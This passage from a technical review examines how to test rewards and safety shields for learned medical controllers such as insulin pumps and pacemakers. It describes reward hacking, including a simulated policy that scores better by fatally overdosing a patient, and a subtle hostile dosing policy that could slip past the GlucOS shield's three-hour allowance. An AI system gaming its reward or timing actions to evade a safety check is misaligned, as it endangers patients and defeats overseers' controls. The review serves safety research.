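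EPIC needs no trained policy and no model of the patient, so it takes little enough computation to run on every version of a reward. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return the best policy for one can lose under the other. But the randomly drawn transitions EPIC uses can include some that no patient could make, such as a glucose jump from 60 to 300 mg/dL in five minutes, and disagreement between the rewards on those transitions still affects the distance.

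STARC (standardised reward comparison), a family of distances introduced by Skalse and others in 2023, compares two rewards using the environment's actual transitions. It removes differences that don't affect how the rewards rank policies, scales both rewards to the same size and measures the remaining gap. The distance is zero only when the two rewards rank all policies identically. A small distance limits how much a policy change can lose on one reward while gaining on the other, and a large distance means that some such change would lose a lot. To calculate the distance, the team needs a model of how patients respond, and the result is only as reliable as that model.

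### Rewards built from written requirements

For some devices, the designers already have detailed requirements and can turn them into a reward. *From Text to Life* (Komp, 2024), a doctoral thesis at the University of Colorado, did this for pacemakers, which send a small electrical pulse to the heart when it misses a beat. Komp started with requirements in English that the manufacturer Boston Scientific released in 2007.

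Komp translated the requirements for two kinds of pacemaker by hand into duration calculus, a logic for statements about how long conditions last. The simpler kind senses and paces one ventricle, a lower chamber of the heart. It must pace if no beat occurs within a set interval, and must ignore signals during a short refractory period after each beat. The dual-chamber kind also senses and paces an atrium, an upper chamber. Its requirements cover the delays between the chambers, upper and lower limits on the heart rate, premature beats, and an early safety pulse when a signal arrives suspiciously soon after an atrial pulse. The dual-chamber translation first appeared in *Correct-by-Construction Reinforcement Learning of Cardiac Pacemakers from Duration Calculus Requirements*, a 2023 paper that Komp co-wrote.

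Software then converts the formulas into a reward machine, a finite-state machine that changes state in response to events and gives a reward according to the state it reaches. For the lower rate limit, the machine moves to a new state at each clock tick after a beat. A pulse at the deadline leads to an accepting state and earns a reward, while an early or missed pulse does neither. An ordinary reward depends only on the current state and action, so it can't reflect whether a pulse was on time unless the state includes the time since the last beat. The reward machine records that time in its own state.

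Komp checked the dual-chamber formulas on two sequences of heartbeats designed to trigger difficult rules. In one, the model delivered the safety pulse at the right moment. In the other, it correctly delayed a pulse that would have broken the upper rate limit, but it failed to restart the ventricular refractory period after a premature beat. Komp left this error in place because it did not affect the later experiments. Two sequences are far too few to rule out other errors, and Komp declared full verification beyond the scope of the thesis.

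Komp also trained a learner on the single-chamber requirements. The learner could pace or wait, and observed only whether the simulated ventricle had beaten. Komp tried five settings, from 6 to 16 clock ticks between beats. For each, a separate program calculated that some policy could meet the requirements with probability 1. The learner found such a policy in four settings and failed completely in the one with 16 ticks. Since the requirements were achievable there too, the training method caused the failure, not the reward. The timing was coarse in all five settings. At 60 beats a minute, even 16 ticks per beat means about 63 milliseconds per tick, while a limit of 130 beats a minute requires a gap of 462 milliseconds between pulses.

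Translating requirements faithfully into a reward preserves any mistakes in them. Komp also trained an agent to cross a slippery grid to a goal without falling into traps, and allowed it to wait. When it reached a square where every move carried at least a one-in-three chance of a trap, it waited forever. Komp had to add a rule against waiting twice in a row.

Where no written requirements exist, a designer can learn the reward machine from examples, but then can't prove that it matches a specification. Komp trained neural networks on 11,000 simulated recordings of correct and faulty pacing. The better type of network scored 0.95 to 0.96 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy. Controllers trained on these learned rewards made no pacing errors in 2 million simulated steps. This is good evidence about those controllers, but it doesn't show that the networks would reward every correct action.

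### When the reference is wrong

None of these methods can show that the reference is what patients need. Somebody has to choose the true objective before computing r or a distance, and write the requirements before turning them into a reward machine.

Komp's last experiment involves a pacemaker that meets its requirements but still treats the patient poorly. In Mobitz II heart block, the ventricles skip some beats, for example every third one. A standard pacemaker supplies the missing beat only when its timer runs out. In one simulated example, natural ventricular beats came 7 ticks after the atrial beat and paced ones came 15 ticks after it. Komp expects this rhythm to feel irregular to a patient. A policy trained on a reward built from the standard requirements would learn to reproduce this rhythm.

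Komp therefore relaxed the timing requirement and gave the most reward for pacing one tick after the natural beat was due. The learned policy came close to this target but did not always hit it. Its pulses fell within 3 ticks of the natural timing, for example at tick 9 of the cycle when natural beats came at tick 6. The new target is medically plausible, but it was Komp's own choice, and the simulated heart could not show whether the new rhythm would feel better to a patient.

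## What proofs can establish about a shield

A proof about a shield needs a model of the patient, because the claim is about what happens after a dose. Given a model and a written safety requirement, a program can work out every safe action in advance. The result then holds for any policy, whatever reward produced it.

### Four glucose bands

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment. The controller chooses an action, and the environment responds with any move the model allows. The controller wins if the play never violates the safety requirement.

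As an example, a toy insulin controller divides glucose into four bands: band 0 is below 70 mg/dL, band 1 is from 70 to 120, band 2 is from 120 to 180, and band 3 is above 180. Glucose must never enter band 0. At each step the controller gives no dose, a small dose that lowers glucose by one band, or a large dose that lowers it by two. A meal may raise glucose by one band in any step, but the shield must keep glucose out of band 0 even if no meal comes.

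A program finds the dangerous states by working backwards from the harm. It starts a list with band 0, then adds any band from which glucose could enter a listed band whatever the controller does. It repeats this until a pass adds nothing. In this example the first pass adds nothing, because glucose never falls when the controller gives no dose. Bands 1 to 3 therefore form the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can keep the patient safe indefinitely.

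The shield permits an action only if every possible outcome lies in the winning region. In band 1 it permits only the choice to give no dose. In band 2 it also permits a small dose, and in band 3 it permits all three choices. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls this the maximally permissive winning strategy and uses the same construction as the original shielding papers.

The result changes if exercise can lower glucose by one band in any step. Glucose can then fall from band 1 to band 0 even without a dose, so the first pass marks band 1 as dangerous. The second pass marks band 2 and the third marks band 3, leaving no winning region and therefore no shield. The designers can make a shield possible again by adding rescue carbohydrate, an action that raises glucose by one band. The shield then requires carbohydrate in band 1, blocks both doses in band 2, and blocks only the large dose in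 band 3.

### A dose that acts one step late

In the version without exercise, suppose that insulin acts one step after the controller gives it, while the shield's model still assumes that it acts at once. A patient in band 2 receives a small dose, which the shield permits, and glucose doesn't change. At the next step the reading is still in band 2, so the shield permits a second small dose. The first dose then acts, and glucose falls to band 1. The shield permits no more insulin, but the second dose is already in the body and lowers glucose to band 0.

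The shield permitted every one of these actions correctly according to its model. The proof was valid and the model was wrong.

Comparing the readings with the model would not have helped in time. Glucose that stays in band 2 after a small dose fits the model, because a meal could have cancelled the dose. A fall to band 1 after the second dose also fits. The first reading to contradict the model is the one in band 0.

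A correct shield has to track the pending dose as well as the glucose band. The backward search then gives these permitted choices:

| Glucose band | Nothing pending | Small dose pending | Large dose pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Dangerous state | Dangerous state |
| 2 | None or small | None | Dangerous state |
| 3 | None, small or large | None or small | None |

In the dangerous states, the pending dose will take glucose into band 0 unless a meal arrives, and the controller can no longer prevent it. The shield keeps the system out of these states by blocking the earlier dose that would lead to them. After the first small dose in band 2, it does not allow a second.

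Alshiekh and colleagues use a water tank to show the same kind of planning. A valve fills a 100-litre tank at up to 2 litres a second, and once open it must stay open for three seconds. Their shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to six more litres could flow in before it can close.

### What the proof leaves to the designer

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one action available, and that the requirement holds for as long as the environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation of the requirement.

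The construction treats any departure from the model as a win for the controller, because the proof doesn't cover that case. So once an observation contradicts the model, the shield permits every action from then on. In the four-band example, an illness or a sensor fault could make glucose appear to drop from band 3 to band 1 with no insulin pending. The shield would then allow a large dose. Könighofer and colleagues say that designers need a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as a fixed action or the safest one available. An insulin pump could stop delivery, but a person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long.

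The proof also establishes little about which safe action the patient receives. When the shield of Alshiekh and colleagues replaces an unsafe action, the proof holds for any safe replacement. With glucose in band 3 and a small dose pending, the shield could replace a large dose with a small one or with none. If the replacement were always no dose, glucose might stay high longer than necessary. A designer has to choose the replacement on clinical grounds and test that choice separately.

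The shield must also stay on after training. A policy that trained with it may never have learned to avoid unsafe doses, because the shield corrected them each time. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that penalising a policy for proposing unsafe actions doesn't guarantee that it will stop proposing them.

Sensor error makes the shield stricter. If a reading can be one band too high, a reading in band 2 might mean that the true value is in band 1. The shield can then permit only doses that are safe in both bands, which leaves no dose at all. For this reason, the shields that Könighofer and colleagues describe for partly observed environments permit fewer actions than are actually safe.

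Four bands are far too coarse for a real device, but the number of states grows quickly as the model becomes finer. If insulin acts for four hours and the model records which of three doses the patient received in each five-minute step, there are 3⁴⁸ possible dose histories, or about 8 × 10²², before glucose is included. The best current methods handle models with billions of states, according to Könighofer and colleagues. Designers therefore have to simplify, for instance by replacing the dose history with one number for the insulin still active. The proof remains valid only if the simplified model still allows everything the patient's body might do.

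### Shields for continuous physiology

Reachability analysis uses ranges of values instead of bands. Suppose a sensor reads 130 mg/dL and may be off by up to 10 in either direction. Insulin given earlier will lower glucose by up to 10, and a proposed dose will lower it by 30 to 50, depending on the patient's sensitivity. Glucose could fall as low as 130 − 10 − 10 − 50 = 60, so the shield blocks the dose. With half the dose, the lowest possible value is 130 − 10 − 10 − 25 = 85, so the shield permits it.

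In a realistic model, the ranges change at every step and depend on one another, so a program encloses them in simple shapes that it can update quickly. Könighofer and colleagues mention a shield that uses zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with flat sides. The shape must enclose the ranges completely for the proof to be valid, but if it is too large, the shield blocks some safe doses.

A forecast that ends at 85 mg/dL can still be dangerous if glucose is falling. One solution is a simplex design, which pairs the learned controller with a simpler, verified backup. The device switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the patient safe.

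A barrier function avoids calculating the whole future. It is a formula h that is zero or more when the patient is safe and negative otherwise. A common rule permits an action only if

h(next step) ≥ (1 − η) × h(now),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, however long treatment lasts.

A controller might give a sedative, which lowers blood pressure, to a patient who is also receiving fluids to raise it. If mean arterial pressure must stay at or above 65 mmHg, h is the pressure minus 65. With η = 0.2, the pressure may fall by at most 4 mmHg in the next minute if it is now 85, but by at most 1 if it is now 70. The shield reduces the sedative as much as needed to keep the fall within this limit.

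The proof works only if the shield always has at least one available action that satisfies the rule. If bleeding lowers the pressure from 70 by 3 mmHg a minute, stopping the sedative is not enough, and the shield must also control fluids or a drug that raises blood pressure. The formula must also account for sedative the patient has already received, just as the insulin shield must account for pending doses. Separate shields for sedation and fluids could fail when used together, even if each is correct on the assumption that the other treatment stays steady.

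In surgery, a shield might keep an instrument out of a zone around a blood vessel during retraction, when the robot holds tissue aside. Researchers have trained policies under hard limits on tissue damage and instrument collisions, according to a review by Shahid and colleagues. Engineers can model a robot arm precisely, but soft tissue stretches and shifts. Shahid and colleagues found seven studies that compared simulated and physical performance in tasks including retraction, cutting and guidewire navigation. Mean position errors differed by at most 0.61 mm, yet success rates differed by as much as 50 percentage points. A designer therefore can't determine how wide the forbidden zone has to be from a small mean error. They found no report of a learned policy operating autonomously on a living patient.

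Other shields rely on a learned forecast that will sometimes be wrong. Their proofs need a limit on how often the forecast errs by more than a given margin, and conformal prediction can estimate such a margin from data. Developers might collect 999 independent test windows, record the largest overestimate of glucose in each, and sort these values from smallest to largest. If a new window comes from the same population, there is at least a 99% probability that its largest overestimate won't exceed the 990th value. The method doesn't assume any particular pattern of errors. But Kwon and colleagues note that the guarantees of such shields often fail to hold when the underlying dynamics change, as they do with a new kind of patient.

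### The theorem behind a predictive glucose shield

The shield of Kwon and colleagues forecasts glucose over the next two hours in 24 steps. Its threshold for predicted lows is 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit.

The theorem assumes that, with probability at least 1 − α, the predictor does not overestimate glucose by more than ε at any point in the window. Under this assumption, if the shield's threshold is 70 + ε, any action the shield permits keeps true glucose at 70 or above throughout the window with probability at least 1 − α.

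The proof is short. With ε = 10, the shield permits an action only if its forecast never drops below 80. If the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than 10, true glucose never drops below 70. The same argument works for high glucose, with underestimates in place of overestimates.

The difficult part is showing that α is small. Kwon and colleagues set the margin at about twice the predictor's root-mean-square error (RMSE), which was 4.42 mg/dL. The RMSE is the square root of the average squared error. It describes the typical error over all steps, but the theorem depends on the worst overestimate in each window.

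A predictor could be exact at 20 of the 24 steps in every window and 10.8 mg/dL too high at the other four. Its RMSE would be about 4.4 mg/dL, almost the same as the published figure, yet it would break the 10 mg/dL limit in every window. The real predictor is unlikely to behave like this, but its RMSE can't rule it out.

Its errors were also much larger on a separate, unseen test set. Even after the predictor adapted to each patient, the mean absolute error was 12.8 mg/dL for adults with type 1 diabetes, 16.3 for adolescents and 30.0 for children. For type 2 diabetes, it was between 8 and 9 for adults and adolescents and about 20 for children. These averages don't disprove the assumption, because they include underestimates, which don't threaten the guarantee against lows. But when the average error is three times the margin, as it is for children with type 1 diabetes, the assumption needs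 direct evidence.

Even a measured α would need careful interpretation, because the theorem requires the predictor to be reliable for each action in each situation, while test data usually give an average over many situations. The shield permits actions with favourable forecasts, and those forecasts are more likely to be overestimates. Suppose the predictor makes large overestimates for 1% of candidate actions and the shield permits 20% of candidates. If every action with a large overestimate is permitted and causes a low, then 5% of permitted actions cause lows.

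### Where the program departs from the theorem

The theorem covers only the actions that the shield permits, but the program can also select an action it has flagged as unsafe, because the penalty only lowers that action's odds. If a policy gives a flagged action a probability of 99.9% and the only alternative is safe, the smallest penalty lowers that probability to 87% and the largest to about 0.03%. The shield's protection therefore depends on how strongly the policy prefers the flagged action, and so partly on the reward used to train it. Kwon and colleagues also chose the size of the penalty separately for each training algorithm, based on performance on validation data. A proof about this shield would have to include the policy, unless the program excluded flagged actions completely.

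The shield screens only the policy's highest-scoring bolus sizes, so the others receive no forecast. Suppose the screened sizes account for 96% of the probability and the shield flags all of them. Applying the smallest penalty to them then raises the unscreened sizes' share from 4% to about 86%, unless another rule penalises those sizes. One such rule discourages all but the two lowest bolus settings while glucose is between 70 and 180, but it doesn't apply above 180.

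The written rule has another weakness when glucose is high. It flags an action if the forecast goes above an upper threshold, set somewhere below 180, at any point in the window. No dose can bring glucose from 250 to below 180 within five minutes, so the rule flags every screened action, including no dose. All of them receive the same penalty, which leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the program follows the rule as written, the forecast gives no protection against a second dose that builds on the first and causes a low 90 minutes later, and a policy is most likely to propose another dose when glucose is high.

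The theorem doesn't apply when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because the forecast check is off. If glucose is at 75 and falling, the policy can still choose the second-lowest bolus setting without a penalty, and the simulator's low-glucose gate doesn't block it. The program also skips the forecast and uses only the fixed rules when it has too little patient history to start the predictor.

A designer could close most of these gaps by excluding flagged actions, checking every bolus size and treating predicted lows separately from predicted highs. The shield would then need a fallback for when no action passes. The gap between 60 and 80 is harder to close, because the forecast check is too sensitive to small errors in that range.

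Excluding flagged actions would not remove the forecast's two-hour limit. A dose passes the check if glucose is forecast to be at 82 mg/dL and falling when the window ends, even though the insulin may keep acting for hours. The winning region in the four-band example excludes such a dose if it makes a later low unavoidable. The theorem of Kwon and colleagues places no equivalent condition on the state at the end of the window.

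### A small risk repeated over a week

Suppose all these gaps are closed and the shield has exactly a 99% chance of keeping glucose at or above 70 in each two-hour window. A week contains 84 such windows. If they were independent, the chance of a week without a breach would be 0.99⁸⁴, or about 43%, and the chance of four weeks without one would be about 3%. For a 99% chance of a week without a breach, the shield would need a chance of about 99.988% in each window.

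Real windows are not independent, because a predictor that is wrong about a patient's insulin sensitivity in the morning will probably be wrong about it again in the afternoon. With the same 99% chance of no breach in each window, the chance of a week without a breach could be anywhere from 16%, if no two breaches ever fell in the same week, to 99%, if all of them fell in the same few weeks.

Breaches may also cluster in particular patients. If one patient in twenty had all of them, that patient would have a breach in 20% of windows, or more than twice a day. The average over all twenty patients would still be 99% of windows without a breach.

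## Simulator experiments that expose faults in a reward

In a simulator experiment, researchers train a policy on the reward and measure how that policy treats virtual patients, whereas proofs about a reward only compare it with another formula.

### Training on the reward and scoring on something else

Before training starts, the team chooses clinical measures that the reward does not contain, such as time with glucose below 54 mg/dL. It also chooses a base policy, such as a conventional insulin controller. It then trains a series of policies on the reward, each with more optimisation than the last, and runs them all on the same virtual patients and meals. With a sound reward, the clinical measures improve as the reward rises. If they get worse instead, the policies are exploiting a fault in the reward. If they become worse than the base policy's, patients would be better off with the base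 policy.

The shield should be off while the reward is tested in the simulator, because a shield that prevents low blood glucose can hide a reward that tolerates it. It also helps to train one more policy, by the same method, directly on the clinical measures. If that policy does well and the policies trained on the reward do badly, the fault is in the reward, not the training.

The series has to include strong policies. The insulin-saving reward from the earlier example penalises only glucose above 250 mg/dL. A weakly trained policy might keep glucose within 80 mg/dL of its target. To stay under 250, it has to aim at 170, so its readings run from 90 to 250, and about 56% are in range if they are spread evenly. A well-trained policy that stays within 10 mg/dL of its target can aim at 240, which leaves none of its readings in range. A team that tested only the weak policy would see mediocre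 control and might well decide that the policy needed more training.

### Nine faulty rewards

Pan and colleagues made the first systematic study of reward hacking, which researchers had known mainly from scattered examples. They sorted the faults in their nine rewards into three types. A reward with the wrong weights includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance, as an insulin reward would if it penalised low glucose too lightly. A reward for the wrong quantity measures a substitute for what matters, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A reward with the wrong scope covers too little of the problem, as an insulin reward would if it scored glucose only in the daytime.

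| Simulator | Fault in the reward | Type | True objective got worse | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 | Penalises harm to health too little | Weights | No | No |
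| Covid-19 | Ignores political cost | Quantity | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalises shooting | Quantity | No | No |
| Glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Quantity | Yes | No |

Only one of the four rewards with wrong weights made the true objective worse, compared with four of the other five. Nine cases are too few for a general rule, and a large enough error in the weights could do as much harm as any other fault. Still, the result suggests that reviewers should check what a reward leaves out before they check its weights.

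Pan and colleagues made policies stronger mainly by enlarging their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulator. In four cases, the true objective dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size, because the policy had switched to a different strategy. The cars that learned to stop on the slip road are one example. In the Covid-19 simulator, larger networks learned to impose restrictions before infections were visible. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but caused political damage that the reward did not measure. Nobody could have predicted such a shift from the trend in smaller networks.

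Network size is only one measure of an agent's strength. Pan and colleagues also trained an Atari agent for longer on a reward that underweighted smooth movement, and the true objective improved at first and then declined. The Atari reward of this kind in the table is not among the five that failed. When they let the agent in the traffic simulator choose its acceleration in finer steps, the reward stayed about the same but the true objective fell. For an insulin pump, the equivalent of step size is the smallest change in dose it can deliver, so a reward that passed its tests on one pump may need testing again on a more precise one.

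### Choosing the true objective

In the glucose case, the change was gradual. As the networks got larger, they reduced the risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low glucose) but used more insulin to do it. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit for hypoglycaemia at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. At these prices, the larger network's treatment cost more overall. Pan and colleagues counted this as misalignment because the true objective in their study was expected cost.

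Many clinicians would call the same result an improvement, as would anyone who took health risk as the true objective, which Laidlaw and colleagues later did. Even the original study is inconsistent about the true objective. In its summary of the nine rewards, the glucose objective is to minimise health risk, but in its account of the experiment, the true objective is cost.

Choosing between them is a value judgement that simulation results can't settle. A team can at least choose before it sees the results, and report the other measures too. A reader who weighs insulin costs differently can then draw a different conclusion from the same experiment.

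### An insulin controller trained to save money

The glucose experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, which used a cost-driven reward, includes every part of the basic test. The reward correlated with the true objective under the base policy. The researchers trained each kind of policy five times with different random seeds and reported the median.

| Policy | True objective (thousands; nearer zero is better) |
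|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained freely on the faulty reward | −599.0 |
| Trained on the faulty reward, kept close to the base policy's doses | −73.4 |
| Trained on the faulty reward, kept close to the base policy's states and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true objective | −43.4 |

The freely trained policy scored more than eight times worse than the base policy. Its five runs scored nearly the same, so bad luck in training does not explain the result. The training method found good treatment when it used the true objective, which leaves the reward as the cause.

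Laidlaw and colleagues trained the third and fourth policies on the same faulty reward, minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. For the third, the penalty depended on how much its dosing differed from the base policy's. They tried 21 versions of this penalty, using two formulas at a range of strengths, and none produced a median score better than the base policy's. The weakest penalties barely reduced the reward hacking, and the best of the stronger ones only brought the score back to about the base policy's level.

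Small differences in dose add up. Suppose a policy trims each five-minute dose just enough to leave glucose 0.5 mg/dL higher than it would otherwise be. If nothing corrects this, glucose is 60 mg/dL higher after ten hours. Each of the 120 doses was close to what the base policy would have given in the same situation, so the penalty for departing from that policy stays small, even though glucose has reached levels the base policy rarely allows.

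The fourth policy was trained with the χ² penalty described earlier. To estimate χ², Laidlaw and colleagues repeatedly ran both policies and trained a second neural network to tell their records apart. They subtracted a large amount from the reward in situations that the network scored as much more typical of the new policy. Drifting up to 250 mg/dL therefore incurred a large penalty, however small the steps that led there. The resulting policy improved on the base policy by about 86% as much as a policy trained on the true objective did.

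That figure comes from the best of the seven strengths they tried for this penalty, only three of which beat the base policy. The weakest penalty scored −164.0 and the strongest −113.3. They picked the best one by scoring the policies on the true objective, which they could do because researchers can declare one formula to be true in a simulator. The designer of a real device would have to set the strength without that formula, or with an imperfect substitute for it.

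Pan and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to detect reward hacking by comparing a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. They tested three detectors on traffic and Covid-19 policies. Each did worse than guessing, or only a little better, on at least one of the five tasks. These experiments did not involve insulin, but they add to the doubts about checks that look only for unusual doses.

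### Repairing a reward with feedback

Keeping a policy close to the base policy does not fix the faulty reward, and it works poorly if the base policy is poor. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) instead correct the reward in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method trains a policy on the current reward, runs it alongside a reference policy, and asks a judge which of two courses of treatment is better. A neural network learns a correction from the answers, and the method adds this correction to the original reward. The cycle then repeats with the corrected reward.

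Two rules keep the correction small. The method is designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it already agrees with the judge. Where they disagree, the method corrects the reward, preferably by lowering it for the worse course instead of raising it for the better one. The second rule suits rewards that are too high for bad behaviour. The cost-driven glucose reward doesn't fit that pattern, because it also penalises good treatment for using insulin. Even so, the repaired reward produced policies that beat the reference policy in the glucose simulator. Over nine runs per method, it also did significantly better than each alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in at least one round of repair.

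Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a formula to judge each pair, generating the answers from the true objective with some random error, and then scored the policies on the same objective. The experiments therefore show that the method can recover a known objective from comparisons, but not that clinicians could supply those comparisons. Each round for glucose used 1,521 pairs of courses, each lasting up to nearly a week. At one minute per pair, a clinician would need about 25 hours for a single round. Clinicians may also answer less consistently than the formula, and doubling the noise in the answers made the results worse in a simple grid simulation.

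When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired glucose reward for about as long as they had during the repair, the policies did well, but with much longer training they performed worse. The paper recommends training any new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair, which was 1.5 million simulated steps for each glucose policy. The team had chosen that number to save computing time, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues used 50 million steps in their experiment. The advice is sensible, but it means that the reward is only known to work up to a certain amount of training, and a company that later trains its controller for longer would have to test the reward again.

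### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more pessimistic approach. They assume only that the true objective has a certain correlation with the faulty reward under the base policy. Many objectives meet this condition, and the method trains the policy to maximize its lowest score across them.

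This gives a tighter guarantee than the correlated-proxy bound of Laidlaw and colleagues. With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of one standard deviation and a χ² of 1, the new formula guarantees a true improvement of 0.9 standard deviations, while the old one guarantees 0.63. But both formulas reach zero at the same χ², about 5.3 in this example, so the new one guarantees more improvement only for policies that the old one already covered.

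Designers who know which quantities matter can narrow the set of possible objectives. For insulin, these quantities might be time with low glucose, time with high glucose and the amount of insulin used. The worst case is then a list of weights on those quantities, which a clinician can read and reject as unreasonable. Liu and colleagues report that their policies had better worst-case scores than those of the earlier method across five environments. They trained the policies to do this, so the result is weaker evidence about treatment than a score on separate clinical measures would be. The designer still has to choose the correlation, and the guarantee does not apply if the true objective is less correlated with the reward than the designer assumed.

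### Penalties for ending an episode early

The experiments so far used rewards that researchers had deliberately made faulty. Rewards meant to produce good treatment can also have faults, and a common one comes from how a simulation ends.

Many glucose rewards are the negative of a risk score, so the policy is penalised at every step. In the simulator that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used, all rewards are zero after a virtual patient dies, so death ends the penalties. Suppose a policy that can't yet control glucose well holds it at 240 mg/dL, with a risk index of 20 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its long-run total reward is −2,000. A huge overdose might bring an hour of readings with an average index of 60, followed by death and rewards of zero. That total is about −680, so the policy gets a higher total reward by killing the patient.

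A policy that kept the average index at 5 would total −500 and beat both. A learner that found good treatment early might therefore never show the fault, while one that struggled could settle on the overdose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (Fox, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced the glucose simulation behind these reward-hacking experiments and addressed this problem by penalizing episodes that end early. In the example, the penalty has to exceed about 1,500 to make the overdose score worse than a steady 240. It would have to be larger if the policy's alternative were worse than that.

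The scoring needs the same care as the reward. If the team averages risk over the steps before death, or adds it up over a run that stopped early, a fatal run can look better than a long run of mediocre control. Reporting deaths separately avoids this. The penalty doesn't cover serious lows that the virtual patient survives, so how much those lows count still depends on the risk score.

### Checking a reward by correlation

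Kwon and colleagues' comparison of their training signals with clinical measures, described earlier, is a useful check against gross errors. A reward with the wrong sign, or one that ignored high glucose altogether, would probably fail it.

A strong correlation between reward and time in range can still hide a fault that matters in training. For example, seven policies might have times in range of 83%, 84% and so on up to 89%, while an eighth has only 37%. These numbers resemble the spread among the eight algorithms that Kwon and colleagues trained, but the reward in this example is invented. It gives the poor policy a score of 37 and ranks the other seven in reverse, from 83 for the best to 89 for the worst. The correlation is still 0.97, because the poor policy is so far from the others. This reward would push a learner that had already reached the good group towards the worst policy in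 it. Nothing suggests that the real reward has this fault, but a correlation alone could not rule it out, so the team would also need to check the ranking among the best policies.

A reward can correlate with the true objective under one policy's ordinary behaviour and still be hacked by a policy trained on it. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs of a policy from very early in training, and again for the version that scored highest on the faulty reward. In most cases the correlation was positive both times, though weaker after training, and reward hacking still occurred. In the insulin experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, the correlation under the base policy came from records in which glucose was usually well controlled. The trained policy took patients to glucose levels that were rare in those records, where saving insulin conflicts with protecting health.

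A better check includes policies trained on other rewards, some of them deliberately bad. Scoring an existing policy on a new reward takes no training, so a team could keep a collection of bad controllers, such as one that saves insulin and one that causes frequent lows. The team could then confirm that each new version of the reward ranks them below the base policy. This check only catches faults that people have already thought of. To find others, the team still has to train strong policies on the reward itself and look at how they treat patients.

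### Harms outside the simulator

All of these tests can detect only harms that affect what the simulator calculates. If its main output is glucose, the clinical measures can only summarize glucose, and a reward can pass on all of them while ignoring other harms. For example, the virtual patients of Kwon and colleagues always eat what the controller recommends, so a policy could keep glucose in range by recommending a little extra insulin and then a snack, many times a day and through the night. A real person might gain weight, sleep badly or stop following the advice. The simulator would still show excellent control, and more training would not reveal the problem.

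Errors in the simulator can also mislead the test. Some agents trained by Pan and colleagues on the Atari game found a bug that stopped their plane at the start of a level while the game carried on, which earned a high reward for surviving without shooting. A policy could exploit a faulty equation in a glucose simulator in the same way. If virtual patients recovered from lows faster than real people do, a policy could learn to dose aggressively and still score well on both the reward and the clinical measures, since both would depend on the same equation. Running the policy in a second simulator with independent equations might expose the error. But most insulin research builds on the UVA/Padova model, so a second simulator may well share the error, and researchers would then need data from real patients to find it.

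## Simulator experiments that attack the shield, alone and with the policy

Researchers test a reward by training strong policies with the shield switched off. A good policy seldom proposes a dose the shield should stop, so to test the shield they can replace the trained policy with something much worse.

### Hostile proposals

The tester connects the shield to a simulated patient and sends the shield doses from a program that doesn't try to treat the patient well. The program might choose doses at random, propose the largest dose every five minutes, or wait until glucose is low and falling before proposing a large one. The tester also varies the patient and the sensor. For example, sleeping on a glucose sensor can make it read low, and a shield that relies on that reading will then stop insulin unnecessarily.

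The main results are three counts. A missed violation is a dose that the shield permits and that leads to a harm on the shield's list. A needless intervention is a change the shield makes to a dose that would have done no harm. A failed recovery occurs when the patient starts in danger and the shield doesn't bring them to safety, although it still could.

Needless interventions are hard to identify in a real person because nobody can see what the blocked dose would have done. In a simulator, the tester can save the patient's state at each intervention and rerun the next few hours with the blocked dose. If no harm follows, the intervention was needless.

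Suppose 200 of 10,000 hostile proposed doses are dangerous. The shield blocks 190 of them, along with 490 of the 9,800 safe ones, so it misses 5% of dangerous doses and blocks 5% of safe ones. About 28% of its interventions are justified. With a good policy that proposes one dangerous dose in 10,000, the same shield would still block about 500 doses, nearly all of them safe. The two error rates therefore describe the shield better than the share of its interventions that are justified, which depends heavily on the policy.

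*GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) tested a shield against a malicious policy. The insulin system lets people load any learned dosing model, so its shield has to cope with a malicious one. Every five minutes, the learned model and a simple PID controller each compute a dose. The shield tracks how far the learned model's doses have departed from the simple controller's over the past three hours. The model's doses may exceed the controller's by up to three hours' worth of background insulin, the steady supply a person needs even without food. Beyond that, the shield holds the dose within bounds set by the simple controller.

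The hostile policy gave ten times the insulin dose computed by a well-tuned model. Without the shield, the 21 virtual patients spent all their time with glucose below 70 mg/dL, which would have killed real people. With the shield, they spent an average of 78.2% of their time in range. Venugopalan and colleagues report similar results for a policy that gave too little insulin.

This is good evidence against a crude attack. But the goal was to keep time below 70 mg/dL under 4%, and time in range doesn't separate lows from highs. Venugopalan and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only extreme attacks. A policy that always overdoses uses up its allowance early. A subtler one could dose safely until glucose was at 80 mg/dL and falling, then deliver the whole allowance at once. The total over three hours might be no higher than usual, but most of the insulin would arrive when it was most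 likely to cause a low.

### Searching for a failure

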